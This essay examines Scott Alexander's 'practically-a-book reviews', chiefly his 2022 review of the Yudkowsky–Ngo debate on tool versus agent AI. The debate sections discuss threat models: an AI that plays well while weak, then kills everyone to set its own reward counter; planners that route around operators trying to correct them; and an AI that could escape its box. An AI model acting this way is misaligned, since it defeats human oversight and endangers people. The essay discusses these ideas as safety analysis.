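# Scott Alexander's "practically-a-book reviews" of debates

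## What Alexander calls a practically-a-book review

"Practically-A-Book Review" is a title that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives to some of his reviews of long works that did not come out as books, including a news feature, a filmed debate and a series of blog posts. He retells the work for people who have not read or watched it, explains the background, and gives his opinion of it. Two of these reviews cover debates, one about the dangers of advanced AI and one about whether the COVID virus came from a laboratory.

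Scott Alexander is the pen name of Scott Alexander Siskind, who lives in the San Francisco Bay Area. His blog, Astral Codex Ten, covers science, medicine (especially psychiatry), philosophy, politics and futurism, according to Wikipedia's article *Slate Star Codex*. He started it in 2021 as the successor to his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, which ended in 2020. By then he had written over 1,500 posts, according to Crawford (2021), who compiled a beginner's guide to them.

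Book reviews are one of the most common kinds of post on both blogs. For *The walled marketplace of ideas*, the blogger titotal went through all the public ones up to about September 2024 and found roughly a hundred. Alexander discusses a book's main ideas at length but gives no star rating and, by titotal's reading, usually no explicit verdict. Judging by tone, titotal classed 61% of the reviews as positive or mostly positive. That figure is rough, since titotal calls the classification subjective and openly dislikes Alexander. The count excludes the practically-a-book reviews, which titotal treated as a separate kind.

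Alexander has used the label at least five times:

- In February 2015, on Slate Star Codex, *Practically-A-Book Review: Dying To Be Free* covered a 20,000-word Huffington Post article on the treatment of heroin addiction.
- In January 2018 he reviewed the white paper of Luna, a company that proposed to run a dating service on a blockchain, the kind of shared ledger that underlies cryptocurrencies. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018) has an audio reading of the post.
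- In January 2022, on the new blog, *Practically-a-book review: Yudkowsky contra Ngo on agents* covered a written dialogue between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI.
- In March 2024, *Practically-A-Book Review: Rootclaim $100,000 Lab Leak Debate* covered 15 hours of filmed argument about the origin of COVID.
- In July 2025, *Practically-A-Book Review: Byrnes on Trance* covered a series of blog posts on the mind by Steven Byrnes, a physicist and AI researcher who also writes about neuroscience.

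There may be others. Only the reviews from 2022 and 2024 concern a dispute, so the label seems to depend more on the length of the source than on disagreement. Alexander isn't strict about length either, since twenty thousand words is well short of most books. He opens the 2015 review by complaining that the article could have been a quarter as long.

### What the posts have in common

Alexander usually begins by explaining why he reviewed the source. In the 2022 review, he says the AI dialogue interested him because prominent AI researchers rarely publish their arguments with one another. He writes that the heroin article gets a lot right and that its length will probably put most people off.

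Alexander then gives background. Before he gets to the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Ngo, he lays out several strong assumptions that both start from, at least for the sake of argument. He opens the Rootclaim review by introducing the entrepreneur Saar Wilf, who took one side of the debate, and Bayesian reasoning, the mathematics of weighing evidence, which Wilf's method relies on. In the heroin article, he explains that suboxone is a slow-acting opioid medicine that prevents withdrawal and reduces the craving for heroin without getting people very high.

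Most of each post retells the original in everyday words, but how much Alexander quotes varies a lot. In 2022 he pasted in long exchanges from the dialogue and followed them with his own explanations, so readers can compare the two. In 2025 he quoted almost nothing from Byrnes beyond single terms, which makes that review smoother to read but harder to check.

Alexander also brings his own examples. In the heroin article, he described a homeless patient from his hospital work who was doing well on suboxone but had developed an alcohol problem and needed supervised housing. None of the half-dozen or so houses in the area would take him, because they counted suboxone as a drug. In 2022, Alexander invented a thought experiment about a perfected text predictor.

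Alexander's judgement can come anywhere in the post. He agreed with the heroin article's pessimism, then discussed questions largely unrelated to its thesis, such as whether the failure of strict rehabilitation centres counts against the conservative case for tight communities. In 2022 he reported that Yudkowsky had talked him out of an argument he once found convincing.

Most of the posts also direct readers to the source. In the 2022 review, Alexander linked to the transcript and warned that it was very long. In 2024 he put each session's video next to his summary, and in the subtitle he told readers that they should watch the debate even though he had spared them the need. The exception is the 2015 review, where he regrets that people won't read the article but doesn't urge them to.

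Alexander writes for people who haven't seen the source, so he can't skip the points he accepts, as someone writing a rebuttal can. A transcript would give readers every word, but in the order the participants spoke, and it would not spell out their unstated assumptions. An abstract is short but tends to lose the argument. For example, the machine-written abstract in a bibliography's entry for the 2022 review includes Yudkowsky's claim that the line between tools and agents blurs as AIs become more sophisticated, but none of his reasons, which take up much of Alexander's post.

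### From ambiguous pictures to trance

The Byrnes review is a good one to examine because its source is by one person and entirely in writing. Byrnes's *Intuitive Self-Models* (2024), a series of eight posts, starts from the idea that the brain learns to predict its incoming data by building models of whatever lies behind the data, such as trucks, shoes and birds. The brain also builds models of its own workings. Byrnes calls these intuitive self-models and uses them to explain free will, hypnotism, multiple personality, meditation and hearing voices.

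Alexander reaches this idea through optical illusions. He explains that we see the brain's guess about what produced the raw data from our eyes, not the data itself. In the checker-shadow illusion, two squares of the same colour look black and white because the brain allows for a shadow. Other pictures fit two guesses about equally well. A staircase can look right side up or upside down, and an animation of a spinning dancer can seem to turn clockwise or counterclockwise. The viewer sees one version as fact until the picture flips. Neither direction is the real one, because the dancer is only a pattern of shifting pixels.

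Alexander then applies this to the mind. At the level of neurons, some pattern of firing becomes stable for a while, takes on a positive value, and sets off a movement. The person experiences this as having thought of something, wanted it and decided to do it. The "I" who does the wanting and deciding is part of the brain's model, and Alexander, following Byrnes, calls it the homunculus (Latin for "little man"). The model usually works well. For example, someone whose arm jerks during a seizure can say that they didn't move it, and everyone understands. But the model is still a guess, and the guess that a hypnotist or a spirit is moving the body can sometimes fit the same experience.

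On this account, going into a trance means switching from the old model to the new one. In Alexander's four steps, the person starts with a strong belief that the new model is plausible, relaxes, suppresses the evidence for the old model, and gathers evidence for the new one.

He illustrates them with a stage hypnosis show. The subject stays quiet and still, and so has few experiences of acting by choice. Watching a pendulum tires the eyes, so when the hypnotist says the subject's eyelids are getting heavy, the hypnotist seems to be causing it. Later the hypnotist orders the subject to jump. The subject feels pressure to do it because an audience is waiting and refusing would be awkward. That pressure actually comes from a complicated mix of social motives, but "The hypnotist is controlling me" is a much simpler explanation. If the earlier steps have gone well, the subject stops treating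 it as a hypothesis and starts to feel it as a fact. The subject then jumps for no apparent reason, which is further evidence for it.

Alexander applies the same idea to multiple personality, the loss of self on ketamine, and the psychologist Julian Jaynes's theory that Bronze Age people felt their actions as commands from gods. He is most pleased with how it helps explain Buddhist enlightenment. People describe enlightenment as arriving in an instant, which had always baffled him because very little in psychology happens that fast. One exception is the flip between two ways of seeing an ambiguous picture.

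### The review beside Byrnes's own post

Alexander uses the word "homunculus", which was Byrnes's term when Alexander wrote the review. In January 2026 Byrnes replaced it with "Active Self" throughout the series, and he says in the changelog to the fourth post, *Trance* (2024), that the substance is the same. Both terms refer to what people, in their intuitive picture of themselves, credit with their deliberate acts.

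The comparison with the spinning dancer comes from Byrnes, who uses it partly to show how hard such a flip is. Alexander plays down this difficulty. Byrnes managed to see the dancer turn clockwise for only a few seconds, until he blinked, and he compares shifting intuitive models to herding cats.

Alexander also leaves out a distinction that complicates the comparison. Byrnes defines trance by two properties, which can occur separately:

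- For an extended period, the person has no thoughts of the Active Self doing anything.
- The person does things that they would normally put down to the Active Self, but puts them down to something incompatible with it.

When someone is absorbed in a film, the Active Self is missing but no other agent seems to act, and Byrnes classifies this as a flow state. In deep trance, the Active Self is missing and another agent does seem to act. In "lucid trance", another agent seems to perform some actions while the Active Self performs others. Byrnes's example is the nineteenth-century actress Fanny Kemble, who wept real tears in a tragic scene while working out how much room her father would need for his fall. Alexander presents the ordinary self and trance as two rival readings of the same experience, like the two directions in which the spinning dancer illusion can appear to turn. This fits deep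 trance, but it fits Kemble less well because she experienced both at once, and nobody sees the whole dancer turn both ways at once.

The four steps are also Alexander's arrangement. Byrnes lists four "tricks" for starting and maintaining a trance, and they only partly match Alexander's steps.

| Alexander's step | Nearest thing in Byrnes's post |
| --- | --- |
| Believe beforehand that the new model is plausible | Not one of the tricks, though Byrnes remarks that acting students from a culture without trance traditions have fragile trances |
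| Relax | Part of the trick of avoiding deliberate action |
| Suppress evidence for the old model | Avoid any action that you would normally credit to the Active Self |
| Gather evidence for the new model | Seek out illusions in which another agent seems to cause what you do |
| No matching step | Hold in mind something that clashes with your usual self, such as a masked face in the mirror |
| No matching step | Find a "possessor" of high status whom you want to follow |

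In Alexander's hypnosis show, status is a reason to obey. Byrnes describes its role more exactly. He suggests that a person following an order in the ordinary way first thinks that the hypnotist wants them to stand, then thinks that they themselves want to stand, and then stands. If the person is keen enough to do what the hypnotist wants, the second thought can drop out. They stand for the same reason as before, but now it feels as though the hypnotist made their body stand.

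More seriously, Alexander doesn't tell his readers how narrow Byrnes's evidence is. Byrnes says that almost everything he knows about real-world trance comes from one chapter of *Impro* (1979), a book on improvised theatre by the acting teacher Keith Johnstone. He trusts Johnstone but asks readers to treat the claims with some skepticism. Alexander mentions neither Johnstone nor the warning.

Alexander is more careful to flag his own additions and doubts. For example, he adds that the flip must feed back into behaviour. A person who feels that the hypnotist is in charge no longer has to worry about dignity, and so may do a silly dance they would otherwise refuse. Alexander notes that he couldn't find much about this in Byrnes. In *Trance*, Byrnes suggests something similar, that hypnotised people find it unpleasant to decide for themselves because they might do something the hypnotist doesn't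 like. The part about dignity looks like Alexander's own.

The doubt concerns amnesia, because people often report remembering nothing of a trance. Alexander says Byrnes postulates that the self-model helps memories form, and admits that this doesn't really make sense to him. In *Trance*, however, Byrnes describes a problem with recall. Someone with one tune in their head is unlikely to recall a different one, and someone back in their ordinary state has similar trouble recalling memories in which another agent was in control. Byrnes also points out that people with this kind of amnesia do worse than chance on certain memory tests, which would be strange if they had stored nothing. Alexander's own examples, such as how easily old grievances come to mind during a quarrel with a spouse, are also about recall. Byrnes returns to the subject in his next post, but going by *Trance*, the part that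 puzzled Alexander came from Alexander's own paraphrase.

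## How the 2022 review retells the Yudkowsky–Ngo debate on AI agents

Yudkowsky and Ngo debated by text on Discord on 5 and 8 September 2021, for about four hours a day including breaks. Nate Soares moderated. He and Yudkowsky both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI published the logs late that year in a series of conversations on AI risk, and describes them as "deliberately highly unedited and raw". The editors fixed typos, moved some messages to make the conversation easier to follow, and removed the names of people who preferred not to be cited.

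Ngo and Yudkowsky's transcript is about 173,000 characters long, excluding readers' comments. Roughly a quarter of that is summaries that Ngo and Soares wrote between and after the sessions, with Yudkowsky's corrections. Alexander's review is about 28,000 characters long, and nearly a third of it is quotations.

Yudkowsky thought many people would encounter the dialogue through summaries. In a preface, he asked summarizers not to call any idea his "main" one, because what he talks about depends on where the other person is stuck. He preferred the wording "Eliezer replied that". Alexander often writes "Eliezer thinks" instead, and he tells readers what the debate as a whole is about. That helps newcomers, but it is the kind of inference Yudkowsky wanted people to avoid.

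### What both men grant

Alexander lists three assumptions that Yudkowsky and Ngo share. The first is that superintelligent AI is coming, perhaps soon and perhaps too suddenly for anyone to react. The second is that it would be able to destroy the world, for example by designing a bioweapon and bribing a laboratory to make it. The third is that an AI will probably go catastrophically wrong unless someone specifically builds it not to.

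Alexander uses a chess program to explain why an AI would go wrong. Its memory holds a counter that goes up with every win, and training strengthens whatever raises the counter. If the program could change the counter directly, it would no longer need to win. But people might stop it, so its best strategy while it is weak is to play good chess. Once it is strong enough, it would do better to kill everyone and then set the counter as high as it likes.

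This story is Alexander's, and he says that as far as he knows neither speaker is committed to it. Yudkowsky makes a more general point in the dialogue, that optimising very hard for one thing gets you something that was merely correlated with it in training. He and Alexander both illustrate this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but did not make that their conscious goal.

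Ngo concedes less than the list suggests. He opens by agreeing that it looks very difficult to align arbitrarily capable AIs, or get them to do what people intend. But he doubts humans will have to face the hardest version of the problem, because he expects AIs to do most of the work at some point. He also thinks the evidence from the previous decade points towards an easier problem.

The rest of the debate depends on what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act. He expects that, at best, there will be three months to two years when only a few groups have artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. After that, he thinks, too many people will have it, and one of them will increase its power until it destroys the world. One of the early groups therefore has to perform a pivotal act, using its AI to stop everyone else. Yudkowsky argues that this takes an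 AI because, as far as he can tell, humans can't do it on their own.

Yudkowsky's example is to build self-replicating nanomachines that melt all GPUs, the chips on which modern AI runs. Alexander quotes this and keeps returning to nanomachines for the rest of the review. Yudkowsky chose the example only to show how powerful the act must be and how far outside acceptable politics it would fall. He told Ngo that he didn't plan to do it and had something else in mind that would be easier to align.

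Near the end of the first session, Ngo objected that the idea of a pivotal act "builds in doom by default", then agreed to work within it. Alexander says only that Yudkowsky met little pushback, which is fair, but the concession greatly affects what readers can conclude from the debate. For example, Ngo asked about an AI that proves theorems far better than any human and has no goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky thought this might well be possible, but objected that no theorem would save the world. He said that if a rock could save the world, he could build a very safe rock. Someone who doesn't believe that one act has to save the world can take the same exchange as good news about safe, useful AI.

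### Tools and agents

Alexander organises the disagreement around two kinds of AI. A tool AI does one kind of task well and doesn't plan beyond it. For example, a chess engine can beat any human player but can't drive a car. An agent AI makes and carries out plans to reach goals. Alexander takes the distinction from Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, and says Ngo's side in some ways restates Drexler's case for building only tools.

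An obvious problem with that policy is that somebody else will build an agent. So Alexander asks whether a tool could perform the pivotal act. His own examples are designing the GPU-melting nanomachines and answering a question about how to stop other people from building agents. In the dialogue, Ngo instead suggested that the AI do alignment research. Yudkowsky replied that this was more dangerous than nanotechnology, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

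Alexander tells his readers that Yudkowsky and Ngo use different terms from his. They contrast "pattern-recognition" with "consequentialism", by which they mean searching for actions that lead to a chosen result, not the moral theory. Ngo also treats agency as a matter of degree. He thinks an AI could be much better than people at understanding the world while being much less inclined to pursue large goals over long periods.

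Ngo argues that an AI that learns from mathematics or scientific data may have a different balance of abilities from humans because it has a different history. Our ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment and compete with one another, and each generation had to relearn what its parents knew because genes pass on so little knowledge. These conditions favoured seeking power far more than doing science. As evidence, he cites GPT-3, OpenAI's text predictor at the time, which could do some reasoning without being very agentic.

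Alexander makes the case for tools with a historical example that isn't in the dialogue. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that an AI able to beat the best humans at chess might prefer to give up chess and study philosophy, but no chess engine has done so in the decades since. Ngo starts from much the same observation about chess and other "grand challenges" in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a write-up from later in the same month as the dialogue.

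Yudkowsky answered that GPT-3 had memorised a huge number of shallow patterns, which wouldn't be enough for the hard problems. He thought those required deeper ways of thinking that carry over from one subject to another. Human brains evolved to chip handaxes and outwit other humans, but they can also prove theorems. Alexander retells this well, but he leaves out Yudkowsky's most helpful comparison. You can't train a system to drive red cars, Yudkowsky argued, without also giving it nearly everything it needs to drive blue ones. You could perhaps teach it to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to.

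This is probably the main point on which the two men differ, and neither had much evidence. Yudkowsky said that people who don't know what the abilities have in common will imagine them to be more separate than they are. Ngo answered that people also have the opposite bias, and tend to lump the abilities together until they know how each one works. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that any thinking being could both see and hear. Alexander leaves out this exchange, which would have shown his readers that ignorance can make abilities seem either more separate or more unified than they are.

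### The planner that only imagines

In the second session, Ngo tried to separate planning from agency. He described a system that takes a situation and a goal and returns a plan for reaching the goal, then imagined people giving it a situation that wasn't real. In his later summary, he defined a consequentialist as something that has problem-solving skills and uses them to choose actions that achieve its goals. The planner has the skills but doesn't use them that way.

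Alexander finds two safety features in this proposal. The planner is boxed, because it can only describe a plan, and people decide whether to carry it out. It also doesn't treat the real world as special. In his example, it would work on defeating Voldemort in the Harry Potter books the same way it would work on ending world hunger.

Yudkowsky saw little value in boxing a superintelligence. He said it made no obvious difference whether the AI sent DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or a person read them and retyped them into an email. Alexander makes the same point by arguing that people would have to check a plan before building it, but any plan that could work as a pivotal act would be beyond their understanding. He asks readers how good they are at reading nanomachine schematics.

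Alexander quotes in full Yudkowsky's longer reply to the idea of a planner that deals only in hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky granted that the idea was coherent and that such a planner would be somewhat less dangerous. But he said training might produce something that didn't care only about hypothetical situations, just as natural selection didn't produce animals that explicitly aim to spread their genes. A plan that would kill the operators in an imaginary situation might also kill the real ones. And anyone could turn the planner into the dangerous one everyone was worried about by describing the real world to it. Nothing inside it would have to change, he said, because the danger came from "the structure of planning."

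Ngo then wondered whether training could shrink the part of a plan that works against the people carrying it out, for instance by letting only the broad outline through. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion and hoping to keep only the good parts. Soares raised an objection he expected from readers, that describing a plan that would work is still different from executing it. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from being the dangerous thing. A shell command tells a computer to run a program, so he meant one extra line that passes the plan to something that carries it out.

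Alexander moves on here, although Yudkowsky put the argument more clearly a few minutes later. He offered Ngo a one-line program that prints a message telling him to go and save the world. This high-level plan is perfectly safe, he argued, because finding it took no thought. A plan that would work must be hard to find, or people would already be following it, and the danger comes from how hard the AI has to search. Ngo asked whether training could make an AI spend 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating people. Yudkowsky replied that a system which designs nanomachines and spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal.

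In his notes after the session, Soares compares a plan that reliably hits a distant target to a laser that refocuses in fog and redirects itself around mirrors. People who try to switch the AI off or change its aim are obstacles too, so its builders would need a plan that corrects for every obstacle except the builders themselves. MIRI put this comparison at the centre of its own short summary, and Yudkowsky called it a good analogy. Alexander doesn't mention it, so his readers miss the dialogue's best explanation of why an AI that plans well might resist correction.

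Soares says the mathematics doesn't determine which way the laser points, meaning what the AI would aim at. Yudkowsky's pessimism also depends on his view that nobody yet knows how to point it. Soares guessed that Ngo might accept most of the argument and still think people can get by with weaker plans.

### GPT-∞

Alexander's main addition is a thought experiment about GPT-∞. It has five steps:

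1. GPT-∞ is exactly like GPT-3, except that it is infinitely good at its job.
2. Someone gives it the opening of a paper that completely solves the alignment problem. Since it is infinitely good at continuing text, it writes the real paper.
3. Someone gives it the opening of a list of what a malevolent superintelligent agent did in our current situation. By the same reasoning, it gets every action right.
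4. It must therefore contain a completely accurate model of such an agent.
5. To become the agent, it only has to connect that model to its output.

Alexander imagines Ngo proposing the alignment paper, but Ngo never did. The nearest thing in the dialogue is an aside by Yudkowsky, which Alexander doesn't quote. Yudkowsky said that some people hope for a pivotal act that consists only of predicting text. He thought this didn't help, because predicting text about deep reasoning would require the AI to have fully general abilities.

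The weakest premise is that perfect prediction gives true answers. GPT-3 learned from human writing, so the most likely continuation of such an opening is whatever a person would write, which might be a flawed paper or science fiction. Alexander knows this and calls his assumptions silly. But he uses the same assumption for both the alignment paper and the malevolent agent, so a reader who rejects it has to give up both. To keep only the paper, the reader would have to explain why writing it is so much easier than predicting the agent.

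If we grant the premise, the thought experiment shows that a perfect predictor of an agent contains a model of that agent, because it must somehow work out what the agent would do in any situation. But the model needn't be built like the agent. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* makes the related point that predicting human text is a different and harder task than being a human, so it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do.

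The last step is much weaker. Alexander equates "connect model to output device" with Yudkowsky's one line of shell command, but the two seem different. Yudkowsky's line is outside the planner, and a careless person could type it. GPT-∞ already prints the agent's moves in step 3, so anyone who carried them out would be doing what the line does. Alexander has in mind a change inside the network, which training would have to make.

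Alexander says training might not make this change, and he finds the situation less bad than many others because the AI isn't trying to make the change itself. He thinks Yudkowsky fears gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers step by step to improve its score. If the malevolent agent would score higher than the well-behaved tool, enough adjustments might connect the agent by accident.

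The worry depends mostly on that "if", which fits GPT-∞ badly. A text predictor is scored on how well it matches existing text. GPT-∞ already has the best possible score, so an agent inside it couldn't do better, and training wouldn't favor switching it on. The worry makes more sense for an AI that is scored on results during training, because deceiving people or tampering with the scoring could raise its score.

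Alexander returned to this in a follow-up chat with Yudkowsky, *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, where they discussed GPT-2, the smaller predecessor of GPT-3. Yudkowsky said GPT-2 was far less consequentialist than a human, which puzzled Alexander because it imitates text so consistently. Yudkowsky answered that a blender can be very good at blending apples without having that as a goal. He would start to suspect a goal if, in several different kitchens, the blender spat out oranges, climbed off the counter and found its own apples. He added that the training process that produced GPT-2 was itself a sort of consequentialist. So he wasn't saying that every good predictor is close to being an agent, though readers could easily conclude that from GPT-∞.

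### Cats and willpower

Alexander then turns to a passage from earlier in the dialogue, before the planner, that interested him for reasons he calls totally unrelated to AI. Ngo had asked which parts of a cat's brain do the consequentialist work of catching a mouse. Yudkowsky said the work was spread all over the brain, because each failure to catch a mouse adjusts little bits of it. He added that animals can also have a separate rule of searching through imagined plans.

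Alexander had long wondered how the brain weighs impulses against reasoned plans, as when a heroin addict chooses between the drug and food for a child. He took from Yudkowsky the idea that both are just plans, and that each gets stronger or weaker depending on how much reward it produced in the past. Yudkowsky hadn't mentioned willpower, and Alexander notes that the answer is only implied. The passage offers little to readers interested in the argument about AI, but Alexander is open about what excited him.

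### Alexander's verdict

Alexander calls this a weird dialogue to start with, because it takes so much for granted that most of his readers will probably think both men are crazy. He still thinks it captures something important. People who set out to build a tool may end up with an agent by accident if they train for a mind that is really effective at doing things for them. That is why Drexler's case for tools no longer convinces him.

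Alexander is much less sure how likely any of this is. He feels convinced that an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, can accidentally become an agent, but he couldn't say whether the chance is 50% or 99%. He also doesn't know whether an AI in a box could be smart enough to be useful but not smart enough to get out. His uncertainty seems right, because the dialogue consists of arguments about what is possible and what tends to happen by default, and neither speaker gives a way to turn them into a probability.

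When Alexander asked Yudkowsky about this, Yudkowsky gave him a rule of thumb. If something seems to have a 99% chance of working, it has perhaps a 50% chance in real life, and that is when the person judging it is already a careful pessimist. If an optimist gives it 60%, the real chance is below 1%. This is advice on how far to distrust a safety plan, not an estimate of how often an oracle would turn into an agent. Yudkowsky had been just as reluctant to give Ngo a number. In their next conversation, they discussed the chance that an unexpected development, a "miracle" in Yudkowsky's terms, would save humanity. Yudkowsky said he didn't find numbers especially helpful there and probably wouldn't publish one if he had it. When Ngo pressed him, he said the chance was less than 10%, largely because people were so unprepared to make use of a miracle.

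## How accurate the AI review was and what it added to the discussion of AI risk

Ngo posted two corrections to Alexander's review. Alexander called them helpful and made them the comment of the week in *Open Thread 208*, one of Astral Codex Ten's weekly discussion posts. The review still has the original wording, so people who find only the review won't see Ngo's objections.

### Ngo's two corrections

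Alexander had written that Ngo's side of the debate partly repeated Eric Drexler's case for tool AI. In his first correction, Ngo replied that Drexler focuses mainly on modularity. Drexler expects many separate AI services and claims that a system made of them won't be dangerously agentic, whereas Ngo expects single, unified AGIs.

This changes the argument as well as the label. The tools in the review are safe because they are narrow, but Ngo wasn't relying on narrowness. In his dialogue with Yudkowsky, Ngo had in mind an AI that understands mathematics, and perhaps a range of other sciences, more deeply than people do. His later write-up describes a continuous spectrum from memorising patterns to general intelligence. To memorise more patterns, a system has to understand them more abstractly and infer some parts from others. If the patterns come from the real world, it gradually builds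 a model of the world.

Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars is therefore a better objection to Drexler than to Ngo. Ngo can accept that understanding spreads from one subject to another. His argument is weakened only if the pursuit of goals comes with that understanding. Readers who think he is defending narrow programs will probably miss that this is the question.

The second correction concerns what a non-agentic AI lacks. Alexander suggested that Ngo's hypothetical planner "doesn't realize the universe exists, or something to that effect". Ngo prefers to say that a non-agentic AI is very good at matching patterns but has no well-developed motivational system. Such an AI could still know that the universe exists.

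Ngo had said much the same in the first session. He thought people pursue goals because of emotions and reward signals that evolution built into them, and that without these we would be much safer and not much worse at recognising patterns. But Alexander's phrase has some basis in the dialogue, because Ngo also thought an AI might solve scientific problems with very little self-awareness, without knowing that it was an AI or that it was in training.

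Yudkowsky had an answer to both descriptions, so it matters less which is right. He argued that the danger lay in the plan, regardless of what, if anything, the planner cared about. If he is right, an AI's lack of a motivational system won't help much once people ask it for a powerful enough plan. Otherwise, Ngo's version is more believable, since an AI that designs working machines would presumably need to know a good deal about the universe.

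### What the review left out

The review's largest omission is politics. Late in the second session, Ngo brought up two pivotal acts that don't involve nanomachines. One was to monitor every AGI project closely enough that the United States and China could work together without either suspecting the other of secretly racing ahead. The other was to find arguments or demonstrations alarming enough to make the world's main decision-makers hold back progress. Yudkowsky thought the first was politically unrealistic. He said the second amounted to superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst thing to try to align an AI to do.

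Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to how governments would respond to AI risk in the write-up and its comments. Ngo thought governments and wider society would probably put as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into fighting COVID. Yudkowsky replied that banning AI would be far harder than banning chemical weapons, because many countries profit from the chips, and that it would take an effort closer to that of a world war. Carl Shulman, another participant in the MIRI dialogues, pointed out that the most advanced chips all depend on a single supply chain. Yudkowsky shifted his position somewhat in response.

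Ngo ended the write-up by saying that he now thought AI risk was higher than he had believed, because the political measures he had discussed would take too much competent effort to justify his earlier optimism. But he had found Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he expected. Alexander, who found those same arguments persuasive enough to give up on Drexler's case, doesn't mention any of this. The omission is understandable, since he had set out to review the dialogue and not the write-up, but his readers could easily conclude that Ngo had lost the argument about agents.

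Alexander also omits a discussion of how long an AI can keep working towards a goal. Ngo imagined an AI trained to run scientific experiments lasting hours or days. It might be very good at them but forget what it was doing after a week or a month, because its training hadn't rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky agreed that limiting an AI's attention span was an obvious precaution, though he didn't think such precautions would make AI safe. He recalled that the language model TransformerXL was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then handled about 4,000, and he wouldn't have been surprised by another factor of ten. This was one of the few parts of the debate that researchers could have tested at the time.

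### The participants' own summaries

Ngo's summaries of the two sessions are plainer than Alexander's review. Each paragraph is labelled as one man's view "summarized by Richard", and Yudkowsky often corrected the text before publication. When Ngo wrote that alignment techniques "will not be good enough", Yudkowsky objected that his own claim was about the present course, not an inevitable outcome. He was puzzled that people kept depicting him as a fatalist. Ngo added the words "on our current trajectory". When Ngo called consequentialism "the" core concept that people had trouble with, Yudkowsky changed "the" to "a".

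Alexander makes a similar mistake in his introduction, where Yudkowsky goes around insisting that other researchers are doomed. The line is mostly a joke, but nobody was there to add the qualifier "on our current trajectory". The mistake seems easy to make, since Ngo also made it after two long sessions with Yudkowsky.

To check whether Yudkowsky and Ngo had understood each other, Soares restated Yudkowsky's argument at length and asked Ngo to paraphrase it. One of his examples is a startup plan that succeeds almost every time someone follows it. To be that reliable, the plan would have to include ways of dealing with whatever competitors do, perhaps by analysing their psychology and exploiting their weaknesses. The plan is alarming even if nothing resembling an agent wrote it. This example explains Yudkowsky's point about planning more directly than GPT-∞ does, and it doesn't require an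 infinitely good text predictor.

Soares also tried to pinpoint the disagreement. He expected a "phase shift", after which AIs would make much deeper plans than systems like GPT-3, and he thought the real difficulties of alignment began there. He suspected that Ngo found such a shift unlikely, and asked him whether that was right. Alexander's similar question, whether tools can continue their "winning streak", is much easier for newcomers to follow. Ngo and Soares were not writing for newcomers, who would struggle with even the vocabulary of their summaries.

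Alexander can put Yudkowsky's argument into plainer words, but he can't supply premises that Yudkowsky has left out. When Ngo suggested looking at what science and taking over the world have in common, Yudkowsky said he hadn't had much luck explaining that to anyone. He thought people would need to work through exercises, and he hadn't figured out which ones. In his comments on the write-up, he also said he preferred not to publish a list of the abilities that systems like GPT-3 lacked, because he believed a correct list would help people build AGI. Alexander's readers, like Ngo, therefore have to decide how far they trust Yudkowsky's judgement.

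### Alexander's other accounts of Yudkowsky's case

Alexander followed the Ngo review with two more posts on Yudkowsky's disputes, neither of which has "practically-a-book review" in its title. The first, *Biological anchors* (February 2022), covers a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, who used biological comparisons to estimate how much computation advanced AI would need and when it might arrive. In an excerpt from the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, Alexander gives her forecast as a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky rejected the method and expected AI sooner.

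Alexander returned to the report four years later in the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He says that most of Cotra's assumptions have held up better than her critics' challenges to them, but that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Yudkowsky therefore looks better on the date than on the method. In a separate post, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander then shared a point about the new post that he hadn't heard before, from the commenter David Schneider-Joseph. He had given Ngo's contribution similar prominence.

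The second post, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten, April 2022), covers Yudkowsky's dispute with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about whether AI will transform the world gradually or suddenly. Christiano predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Alexander presents the debate as if it happened all at once, although it took place across several blog posts and chat logs. He also talked to Christiano and learned that Christiano, though considered a gradualist, gave a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

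This post covers an argument missing from the Ngo review. Yudkowsky often argues from chimpanzees, whose brains are not so different from ours but who never came close to building a nuclear plant. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimps for technology, so a small change could make a huge difference. AI companies, by contrast, will be looking for useful abilities all along. Alexander compares the chimps to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. Ngo uses a more specific version of Christiano's argument in his write-up. He adds that AIs learn from human culture from the start, so they won't get the sudden boost that humans got from it.

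Alexander is also more willing to argue with Yudkowsky here than in the Ngo review, which on its own might have made him seem a fairly reliable supporter of Yudkowsky. He says Christiano convinced him not to put too much weight on the chimp example. He also doubts Yudkowsky's claim that AI will go almost straight from helping a little with AI research to doing all of it, because in some laboratories interns do much of the work and need the professor only for the hardest problems.

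Alexander's verdict, "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally", rests on what other people believed after the debate, and that evidence is mixed. On the forecasting site Metaculus, Christiano's prediction fell by about four points, to 69%. In an informal survey, where 1 meant strong agreement with Christiano and 9 strong agreement with Yudkowsky, the median moved from 5 to 7. Alexander calls the two results similar. Opinion moved towards Yudkowsky in both, but a median of 7 is on Yudkowsky's side of the scale, which doesn't fit "Paul absolutely".

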